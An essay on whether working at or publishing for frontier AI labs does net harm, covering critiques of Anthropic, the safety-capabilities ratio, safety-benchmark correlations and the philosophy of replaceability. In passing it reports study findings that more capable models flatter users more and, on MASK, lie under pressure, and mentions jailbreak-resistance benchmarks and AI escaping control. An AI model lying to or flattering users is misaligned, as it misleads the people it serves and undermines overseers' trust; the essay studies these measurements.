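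Researchers whose work others would soon have done anyway can still speed up the field, and these small accelerations can add up. Suppose ten ideas each appear a month earlier than they otherwise would have. If the ideas are independent, the field is at most a month ahead. But if nobody can start work on one idea until the previous one is known, the field ends up ten months ahead. Small accelerations are therefore most worrying in foundational work that others build on.

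Conjecture goes further and argues that early gains have especially large effects because progress grows exponentially at first. It illustrates this with a hypothetical curve on which a slight push today brings catastrophe "significantly earlier". This is not quite right for steady exponential growth, where the gap in capability widens over time but a 1 percent gain saves the same five days whether it comes early or late. For those five days to turn into months, early progress has to attract people and money that speed up later work. The products and investors described above can have that effect, but this depends on how markets respond and does not follow from the shape of the curve.

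The forecast that others will act can also help make itself true. One company goes ahead because it expects a second to do so. The second sees the first at work and decides that waiting is too risky. Each can then cite the other as proof that the technology was coming anyway, even if neither would have started alone. From the outside, this looks like a race nobody could have prevented, so the existence of a race today is weak evidence that it was inevitable when the first company joined.

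Since these effects are hard to measure, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Conjecture compares advancing capabilities to stealing, which most people accept might be necessary in extreme circumstances, but only with very good evidence that the circumstances are extreme. It gives two reasons for setting the standard this high. First, people profit from advancing capabilities, so they will find plausible arguments for it whether or not those arguments are sound. Second, any group can go ahead without asking the rest. If nine out of ten groups hold back after estimating the risk, the tenth still goes ahead, and it is likely to be the one that underestimated the risk most. Both are good reasons for suspicion, but neither is evidence that a particular piece of work did harm.

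### The charge against Anthropic's founders

In September 2025 Ellen published a long essay arguing that the researchers behind Anthropic had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start. It focuses on eight people who worked together at OpenAI, most of them on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. Ellen accuses them of scaling up GPT, founding a company that competed on capabilities, lobbying for light regulation, building ties with the military, and campaigning about speculative risks that are cheap to address while neglecting present harms that would cost more to address. Scaling GPT and founding Anthropic matter most in Ellen's view, because each shortened the time available so much that nothing else these people did could make up for it.

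The essay is particularly damaging where it shows how little the researchers' intentions determined the use of their work. Researchers can choose what to build, but somebody else usually decides when to sell it. According to Hao, Amodei planned for OpenAI to scale language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, which would leave time to make them safe. OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3 anyway.

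Ellen warns readers that the essay is a counter-case, not a balanced analysis, because Anthropic's staff already argue their own side well. Ellen concedes that other people at OpenAI, including Sutskever, also directed or pushed the scaling, and that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but still considers Anthropic's approach reckless.

The essay makes a serious case that these researchers sped AI up, but its case for net harm is weaker because it relies on two judgements that many readers will not share. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Ellen also gives almost no weight to the safety research done at either company, partly because Ellen believes nobody can control AGI well enough to keep it safe. This effectively sets B close to zero, so almost any acceleration is enough for net harm. Someone who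 thinks alignment is hard but solvable could accept every date and event in the essay and still disagree that the net effect was harmful.

### Lending talent and a good name

So far the criticism is mostly of people who advance capabilities, but Ellen argues that even people who do only safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic do net harm. One reason is that safety researchers can't keep up while their colleagues make the systems more complex. Methods for inspecting or aligning a model also help to turn it into a product, and demonstrations of dangerous capabilities can even give colleagues ideas. Ellen also argues that managers can move staff to work they never signed up for, and that long hours among well-paid colleagues are bad for anyone's judgement. This fits what Jacob Coxon said when he resigned, that OpenAI and Anthropic were more focused on beating their competitors than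 on safety (reported in Fortune, 2026).

Ellen's last argument is about reputation, and it applies even if the research is excellent. A company that looks serious about safety can recruit idealistic engineers for its capabilities teams, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Ellen calls this "safety-washing". The company can do this without the safety researchers' approval or knowledge, because their names on its papers are enough to make it look serious.

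Amodei's race to the top relies on much the same mechanism, since it needs responsible practices to attract talented people. Critics can accept that they do and still question what those people work on once hired. If a safety team of fifty helps to recruit two hundred capabilities researchers who would otherwise have left the field, the harm from that recruitment could easily outweigh the benefit of the team's research. Recruiting them might be a benefit, however, if they would otherwise have gone to a less careful company. Nobody has published the figures that would settle this.

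The argument also applies to people who recommend the jobs. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, that it was advertising jobs at these companies as a way to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Some of the jobs, such as prompt engineer and IT support, were not safety roles. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, but replied that it did not think safety research at the companies was net harmful and that even a non-safety role could be the best step for some readers. In its own guidance, however, it urged "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Another participant asked whether its recommendations gave the companies a "halo effect", and whether the benefit of having safety-minded people inside outweighed this.

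In the same discussion, a defender of these jobs argued that if a safety-minded candidate turns one down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it. The company would still advertise its concern for safety, only "marginally less effectively", and its staff would hear fewer warnings from colleagues. The defender thought capabilities jobs might be better than safety jobs for warning colleagues, because an "AI safety person" who worries about extinction is easier to dismiss than a worried engineer. People in capabilities jobs would also see more, and could blow the whistle.

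The defender is probably right that one unknown researcher's name makes little difference to a company's reputation, but a famous scientist's name, or everyone's together, would make more. Ellen was thinking of collective action, and believed that if the organisations that advise idealistic people all stopped recommending these companies, many more people would realise that something was wrong. Ellen would even prefer the jobs to go to less talented people who looked untrustworthy, because then the companies would not look better than they were. But if the warnings from inside are useful, a mass departure would end most of them, and the people left behind would be running the same systems.

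### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics made the reputation argument central to a public campaign with *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement says that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI before anyone else does, despite its own warnings that such AI could concentrate power and "escape human control". It accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must not let it gather power "in the name of the greater good". A preamble says the statement singles out Anthropic because, although its rivals are also racing, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

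The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The centre wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition. But six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the centre's newsletter that the centre had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

The signatories include people with opposing views on AI development. Nate Soares and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker, three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, and Connor Leahy and Geoffrey Irving, whose careers illustrate two of the routes of uptake. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre,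 said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see a threat in any company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*).

That breadth makes the statement harder to dismiss as the complaint of one faction, but it also limits what the signatures can prove. Someone who wants AI built faster can't be objecting that Anthropic has sped it up. Some signatories also have business interests of their own, among them Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's company xAI and now runs another AI company. They all endorsed a claim about candour and power, which a person could accept whether they think Anthropic accelerated AI a great deal or hardly at all.

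The centre supported the statement with three specific charges, summarised by Constantin: that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but pitches it to investors as a core advantage, that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and that in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the centre's newsletter had already described the weakening of such commitments as part of a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and so give every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

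Amodei had addressed some of this the month before, in his reply to Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary for flexibility, and described its chip team and its enormous purchases of computing power as ordinary business. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He said these "far outweigh" Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases. He concludes that a company can be the best available option and still be inadequate.

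Amodei's list is a decent answer to the claim that Anthropic's concern for safety is only marketing. Alexander adds that people with nothing to sell share the concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. But a sincere company can still use its reputation to its advantage. So8res describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei began talking about Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. An investor or job applicant who relies on Anthropic's reputation for candour would want to know about that exchange, whatever they think of the company's filters.

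### From harm to wrongdoing

Even if a critic could prove that taking part did net harm, this would not show that anyone acted wrongly. People have to decide on the evidence they have, and a reasonable bet can turn out badly. But this defence gets weaker each time somebody repeats the bet. When Altman and Musk planned OpenAI in 2015, they had little experience of what happens when people start an AI company out of fear of another one. Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI from the inside for years. Someone who starts a careful new competitor today can learn from both histories, and would need to explain what they expect to go differently.

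Taking part might also be wrong even if it reduces the overall danger. Building a technology that could kill everyone exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to take, and some critics think this alone makes the work wrong, however much worse the next developer would be. But Soares leaves the moral question open, and asks whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He objects that Anthropic defends its work as necessary without doing everything it can to make it unnecessary.

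## The middle position: take part only in selected work

Some researchers decide project by project rather than accepting or refusing all dangerous work. One might join an AI company to study how models deceive people but refuse a job making training cheaper, or might publish one result and keep another private. In terms of the formula, they look for work that adds a lot to B, the safety benefit, and very little to A, the harm from speeding others up.

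The idea is older than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For AI, "differential progress" means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that make it necessary, since on this view the order in which the two arrive matters most.

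### The safety–capabilities ratio

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turned this idea into a test for individual projects. A team that wants a model to notice when a situation is unlike anything in its training could improve that skill alone, or it could train a more intelligent model that is better at everything, including this. Either model would score higher on a safety test of that skill. But a more intelligent model can also do more damage if it goes wrong or somebody misuses it, so only the first approach clearly makes people safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general gain in the second case a *capabilities externality*, after the economists' word for a side effect that falls on other people.

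They ask safety researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. A good project improves the "safety-capabilities ratio", and the most cautious researchers should keep any gain in general performance close to zero.

One of their examples is training on human preferences (RLHF), which rewards a model for summaries, answers and code that people like. People prefer smarter models, so this training can make a model generally more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have researchers model lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship. Christiano also does not think research on RLHF is automatically beneficial. Another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs, a calibrated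 model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure, and an honest model reports what it believes. Accuracy is an ordinary capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

Their appendix contains a questionnaire for authors of safety papers. Six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities:

1. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
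2. How might it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
3. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
4. Does it help with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
5. Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do the task?
6. Does it advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a consequence of advancing them?

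Authors answer the first two questions in writing and tick a box for each of the others that applies. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive. The second question is probably the most useful because it makes authors argue against their own work, but they also assess their own answers.

A project with a better ratio of safety to capability can still do less good. Suppose one project produces 20 units of safety and 2 of capability, while another produces 3 units of safety and none of capability. The second has the better ratio, but the first does more good overall unless a unit of capability does more than 8.5 times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. A researcher who only avoids externalities will therefore sometimes choose a project that achieves very little.

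Safety methods that do little to advance AI capabilities may also go unused. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in their own questionnaire for adversarial training, in which researchers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. The method makes image classifiers harder to fool, but it costs more and reduces their ordinary accuracy, so it hardly advances capabilities. For the same reasons, most people who deployed image classifiers did not use it. By contrast, companies adopted RLHF without any pressure from regulators.

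Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the claim that safety researchers must advance capabilities in order to study dangerous systems. They argue that plenty of other people are advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. This reverses the usual replaceability argument by concluding that careful people don't need to build the models if others will build them anyway. The reply is good as long as the builders give outsiders enough access, but Anthropic's case for training its own models assumed that they would not.

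### Testing the safety benchmarks

Two years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and ten colleagues checked whether the field's standard safety benchmarks measured anything separate from capability (Ren, Basart et al., 2024, *Safetywashing*). Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. If more capable models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can present an ordinary upgrade as a safety advance. The researchers call this "safetywashing", a narrower meaning than Remmelt Ellen gives the word.

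They first collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and similar subjects. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its position on that combination:

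Capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight in the analysis. This one number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order. They repeated this with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. They counted any correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

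These are their main results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
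| Hard questions for research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Long texts for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Deliberately altered text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Text altered by stronger attacks | AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
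| Bias when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Resisting prompts that another model wrote | TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Resisting computed strings of text | GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Ethical behaviour in adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
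| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | WMDP | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. Two of these, GPQA and QuALITY, were popular in research on "scalable oversight", which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Methods that improved scores on these tests often just made models better at answering questions. More worryingly, scores on some other benchmarks fell as capability rose. More capable models flattered their users more and knew more that would help someone build a weapon, so these problems were getting worse as the industry advanced.

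How researchers score a test can matter as much as its subject. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with a language model's accuracy at 95.5 percent, but root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 20.1 percent. The Brier score adds how far a model's confidence differs from its success rate to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate, without judging its own reliability any better. Root-mean-square calibration error leaves out the term that rewards accuracy.

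A warning from a benchmark's creators doesn't prevent misuse. The bias test BBQ includes questions with clear factual answers, which its creators added for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

The strong results are more reliable than those near the 40 percent line. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 80 percent across 26 models is compatible with a true value of roughly 60 to 90 percent, while a measured 40 percent is compatible with roughly 0 to 70 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models came from the same few families.

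Ren and colleagues compared models, whereas someone choosing a project needs to know the externalities of a piece of research. A team could raise a score that correlates highly with general capability without improving the capability itself. A team could also improve jailbreak resistance, which is almost unrelated to capability, and reassure the corporate customers whose money pays for the next model. The correlations are good evidence against a company's claim that a higher TruthfulQA score is safety progress, but much weaker evidence about which research speeds up AI.

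They advised researchers to publish the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark and to concentrate on problems that larger models alone will not fix. This is sensible if larger models do fix the other problems in time. A high correlation means that a property improves as models improve, but it doesn't show whether the property will be good enough when a model becomes dangerous.

### What later studies added

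*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by several of the same researchers, follows this advice by separating honesty from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 87.3 percent and with honesty at −59.9 percent. The larger models would have appeared more truthful on TruthfulQA, but the MASK results suggest that they were more accurate and lied at least as readily.

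An AI agent that fails to do anything can look safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) therefore measures how often eight models that operate phones make the safe choice when they manage a relevant action at all. General ability correlated at 0.906 with managing a relevant action but at only 0.239 with choosing safely. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were almost equally good at ordinary phone tasks, at 53.0 and 52.8 percent, but Claude chose safely 88.0 percent of the time and MobileAgent 31.4 percent.

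Some correlations between safety scores and general capability have proved unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when they gave credit for judging both safe and unsafe records correctly, but at only 0.16 when they counted just how well models recognised harmless records. That second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models, so a small sample would have led them to the opposite conclusion. They also found that a program answering "unsafe" every time would beat five of 21 models on R-Judge's official score.

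Better measurement may become more urgent as AI systems take over AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation could speed up capabilities more than safety, because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher needs a score to optimize, and if the safety scores mostly track capability, it will produce more capability even when its work is called safety research.

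A good ratio also leaves out harms unrelated to speed, since a project that adds nothing to capabilities could still help a censor. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the methods that stop a model explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it discussing a massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to consider who else will use alignment research, but they don't want the research to stop.

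### Keeping results private

Researchers who have already done the work can still decide who learns about it. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, was generally not to publish capabilities research. The company also tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities, even when it didn't publish the methods. But the policy did not cover RLHF or Constitutional AI, which Anthropic classed as alignment research, so it left out the work whose side effects people dispute most. It also came after several of Anthropic's founders had published the scaling laws at OpenAI. Secrecy is weak evidence of restraint, since any company has commercial reasons to hide its best techniques from competitors. Holding back the first Claude is better evidence, because it meant giving up publicity and revenue.

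The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit with no product to protect, adopted a stricter policy in November 2018. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Two years later MIRI said this research programme had largely failed. Other researchers had seen too little of it to learn much from the failure.

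The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in work they haven't seen or build on the parts that succeed, and two secretive groups may spend years on the same failed approach. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a careful organisation from an unproductive one.

Some researchers follow a more limited rule and write about an idea only after someone else has published it. If the idea is wrong, they lose little by waiting. If it is right and developers need it to build advanced AI, someone else will eventually find it, and the researchers can then discuss its safety implications openly. Suppose others would find an idea in two years, and the whole field would then need three years to make it safe. Publishing today would bring both the danger and the remedy forward by two years, leaving the same three-year gap between them. Waiting gives two more years for other preparations,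 and any private progress in the meantime shortens the gap. The rule works badly for ideas that mostly help safety, because waiting delays the benefit.

None of these policies helps once other people find the idea independently. Conjecture has its own policy on dangerous information, but a commenter on its essay disputed its example of chain-of-thought prompting. The commenter thought the technique spread when models became smart enough to benefit from it, and that the earlier silence had almost no effect on timelines. Secrecy is most valuable for unusual ideas that need a rare combination of skills, and nearly worthless for ideas that every competent team will soon try.

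### Are externalities only 1 to 10 percent?

All this care is worthwhile only if the side effects are large. In the forum discussion of Conjecture's essay, one reply estimated that they cancel only 1 to 10 percent of the value of safety work. The writer was almost certainly Christiano, whose views the essay had attacked and whose earlier argument the reply turns into numbers. It multiplies three factors:

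- s, the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which it puts at 1 to 10 percent
- e, how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with working on capabilities directly, which it puts at 10 percent
- w, the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month, which it puts at 10

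If s is 10 percent, safety researchers working directly on capabilities would supply about a tenth of the field's progress. Their safety research accidentally supplies a tenth of that, so each month of it brings capabilities forward by 1 percent of a month, or about seven hours. Lost time counts ten times as much as time spent on safety research, so the harm equals 10 percent of the month's safety progress. If s is 1 percent, the harm equals 1 percent of that progress.

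The reply then lowers the estimate to around 1 percent, arguing that research accounts for less than 30 percent of progress toward advanced AI and that the rest comes from more computing power, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people. It adds that avoiding 30 percent of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30 percent, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics. The upper figure can't be literally true, since four times 30 percent is more than all safety work, but the point about crowding is reasonable.

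Most of the disagreement is about e. The reply acknowledges that many people in AI safety would put it nearer 1, or even 10 for good alignment work. Before the reduction for other causes of progress, the harm as a share of the safety benefit would be:

| Value of e | If s is 1% | If s is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100 percent, the side effects cancel the whole benefit. Nobody has measured e, so the estimate is mainly useful for showing how much depends on e.

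The value of w is uncertain too. Another commenter in the discussion argued that making AI look a year more advanced might bring dangerous systems only half a year closer, because investing, making chips and training people take time. If a year of preparation near the end is worth twice as much as a year now, the loss and the gain cancel, although the commenter still thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful. But according to the reply, w should rise as more of the world prepares for AI, so by that reasoning it should be higher in 2026.

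The estimate also covers only accidental side effects. Its author considered deliberate capabilities work a far bigger issue, and Conjecture replied that this was its main concern too. Someone who accepts the low figure can stop worrying about most safety projects, but the figure doesn't justify taking a job training larger models.

Selection can be worthwhile even for accidental effects with a low average. Suppose ten projects have equal safety value, but nine have an e of 0.01 and one has an e of 1. The average is about 0.11, close to the reply's figure, but the one project causes more than 90 percent of the acceleration. If s is 10 percent and w is 10, that project's harm cancels its benefit, while each of the others loses 1 percent of its benefit. Dropping that project would remove nearly all the harm with no net loss of safety, if somebody could identify it in advance.

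## Whether "someone else would do it" excuses doing it

Choosing projects carefully doesn't help an engineer whose job is to advance capabilities by training larger models. The usual defence is that somebody else would do the same. This excuse is older than AI. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said the result of shutting down the country's defence industry would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", as quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*.

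Philosophers who write about the excuse also tend to use weapons as their example. They usually stipulate that somebody else really would do the work, which separates the moral question from the factual one.

### George the chemist

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but says that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater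 zeal. He is offering George the job partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

Utilitarians would say that George should obviously accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams distrusted both the answer and how easily they reach it. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which judges actions by the states of affairs they lead to. If only these matter, it makes no difference whether I or somebody else brings about a bad one. I am then as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do, which Williams called *negative responsibility*. On this view, if George refuses and the other chemist develops a worse weapon, George is responsible for that too.

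Williams objected that this leaves out the other person. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The shooting would result from Jim's refusal, but Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" after Jim refused, he would be lying. Likewise, when a developer says that rivals will build a dangerous system anyway, those rivals could still choose not to.

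Williams's other objection concerns integrity, by which he meant wholeness rather than honesty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). People build their lives around certain commitments, such as the abolition of chemical warfare, and act from them. A utilitarian asks George to treat his commitment as one satisfaction among many, and to drop it because another chemist's ambitions have changed which choice gives the best total. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of anyone, because it would turn George into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available outcome.

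He concluded that George would be wrong to take the job. He thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, but added that nobody could find this out just by asking the utilitarian's questions. So even the excuse's most famous critic believed that a person may sometimes do a terrible thing to stop someone else from doing worse.

A common reply is that a refusal like George's or Jim's is squeamish and self-indulgent. Williams answered that this begs the question, because a man who refuses sees his reluctance as an expression of his belief that accepting would be wrong, rather than as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's interests.

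The older chemist wants George in the job because George would do it with less energy than his rival. Anthropic, as a careful AI company, can't promise similar restraint, because its strategy depends on having models at the frontier. It has to argue that it does the work more safely, even if it does it just as fast.

### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover discussed a similar scientist in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which the journal *Etyka* later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He noticed that the same argument would also excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody else will always be willing to do it. Few people would accept that, but Glover thought the argument very hard to refute for anyone who judges decisions by their consequences.

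Glover began with a weaker excuse, that my contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so they return and each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total, even if nobody could notice that share. This *principle of divisibility* supports Conjecture's complaint about researchers who each dismiss their own small contribution to capabilities.

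The principle does not defeat the stronger excuse. If another bandit is waiting to take any bean I leave, the villagers lose the same number whatever I do. Glover therefore looked for side effects that the scientist had left out:

- A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for useful research instead. The person who takes it might not have chosen useful work anyway.
- Accepting makes the work more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle makes it slightly less so. A candidate who merely fails to get the job does nothing to discredit it.
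- Someone who takes the job in order to do it slowly has to pretend all the time, and it is hard to keep that dishonesty out of the rest of life.
- One person's decision can affect other people's, and theirs can affect still more. Glover called these effects *spirals* and compared them to a run on a currency.

Glover also thought that scientists who took the job would be less effective critics of such work, because they would look like hypocrites. That seems less true in AI, where the July 2026 letter calling for ways to slow development carried more weight because of its signatories' jobs.

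Williams had already considered some of these side effects. He complained that people accept very weak evidence for them when they support the respectable answer, and he thought George was too obscure to set a precedent. Both points are fair, but the second doesn't apply to the founders of AI companies, because other founders watch their decisions and sometimes copy them.

Glover admitted that the side effects do not always give someone a reason to refuse. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might find that refusing does no good overall, and Glover said we should then accept the excuse. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that the lie may come into the world, even rule it, but not through him. Someone who follows this principle may keep clean hands while other people suffer for it. Glover compared this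 attitude to that of a wicked old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a burning lake with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off and shouts that the onion is hers. It breaks, and she falls back in.

Glover replied that people often revise their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, consider what medicine gains from them, and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. An atheist may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday morning, so we can't judge whether a feeling is a good guide by how strong it is.

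### What the replacement does next

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to the choice of a career. He gives the example of Sophie, who could work for a charity as a doctor and save ten lives a week. If she turns the job down, the charity will hire somebody slightly less effective who saves nine, so by taking it she makes a difference of only one life a week.

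Replaceability can reduce the harm a person causes in the same way. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company to donate much of her salary. If somebody else would have done the job and caused the same emissions, her choice makes nobody worse off and benefits the recipients of her donations. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill doesn't extend the argument to "reprehensible" careers such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

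In MacAskill's example, the charity's second choice is a slightly worse doctor than Sophie because the charity is good at hiring, but he sees no reason to think that she would cause more emissions than her replacement at the petrochemical company. If that company is good at hiring too, its first choice probably helps it produce more oil than its second choice would. Much of the good in the example comes from Sophie's donations, so an AI researcher who doesn't give away a large part of their pay has to show that they do good through the job itself.

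Benjamin Todd's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference* (2012) criticises comparing a worker only with the person who would otherwise have got the job. If the worker takes the job, that person takes a different one, which displaces someone else, and so on down a chain. The full effect of accepting a job includes every step.

Suppose a frontier developer offers a job to Ana, a careful engineer. Her work would cause 10 units of harm a year by speeding up capabilities, and her warnings to colleagues would prevent 3, for a net harm of 7. If she declines, the company will hire Ben, who would cause 8 and prevent none. Meanwhile, a rival plans to hire Carla, who would cause 7. The numbers are invented, and the totals include the harm from all three people.

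| What happens if Ana takes the job | Total harm if she accepts | Total harm if she declines | Effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben leaves AI, and Carla joins the rival | 14 | 15 | 1 less |
| Ben joins the rival, and Carla leaves AI | 15 | 15 | None |
| The rival hires both Ben and Carla | 22 | 15 | 7 more |

Ana looks like the better choice when compared with Ben alone. Her advantage disappears if Ben pushes Carla out of the field. If the rival has room for both Ben and Carla, Ana adds her whole net harm, just as she would if nobody could have replaced her. And if Ana would otherwise have done outside research that prevented 4 units of harm, she should decline in all three cases.

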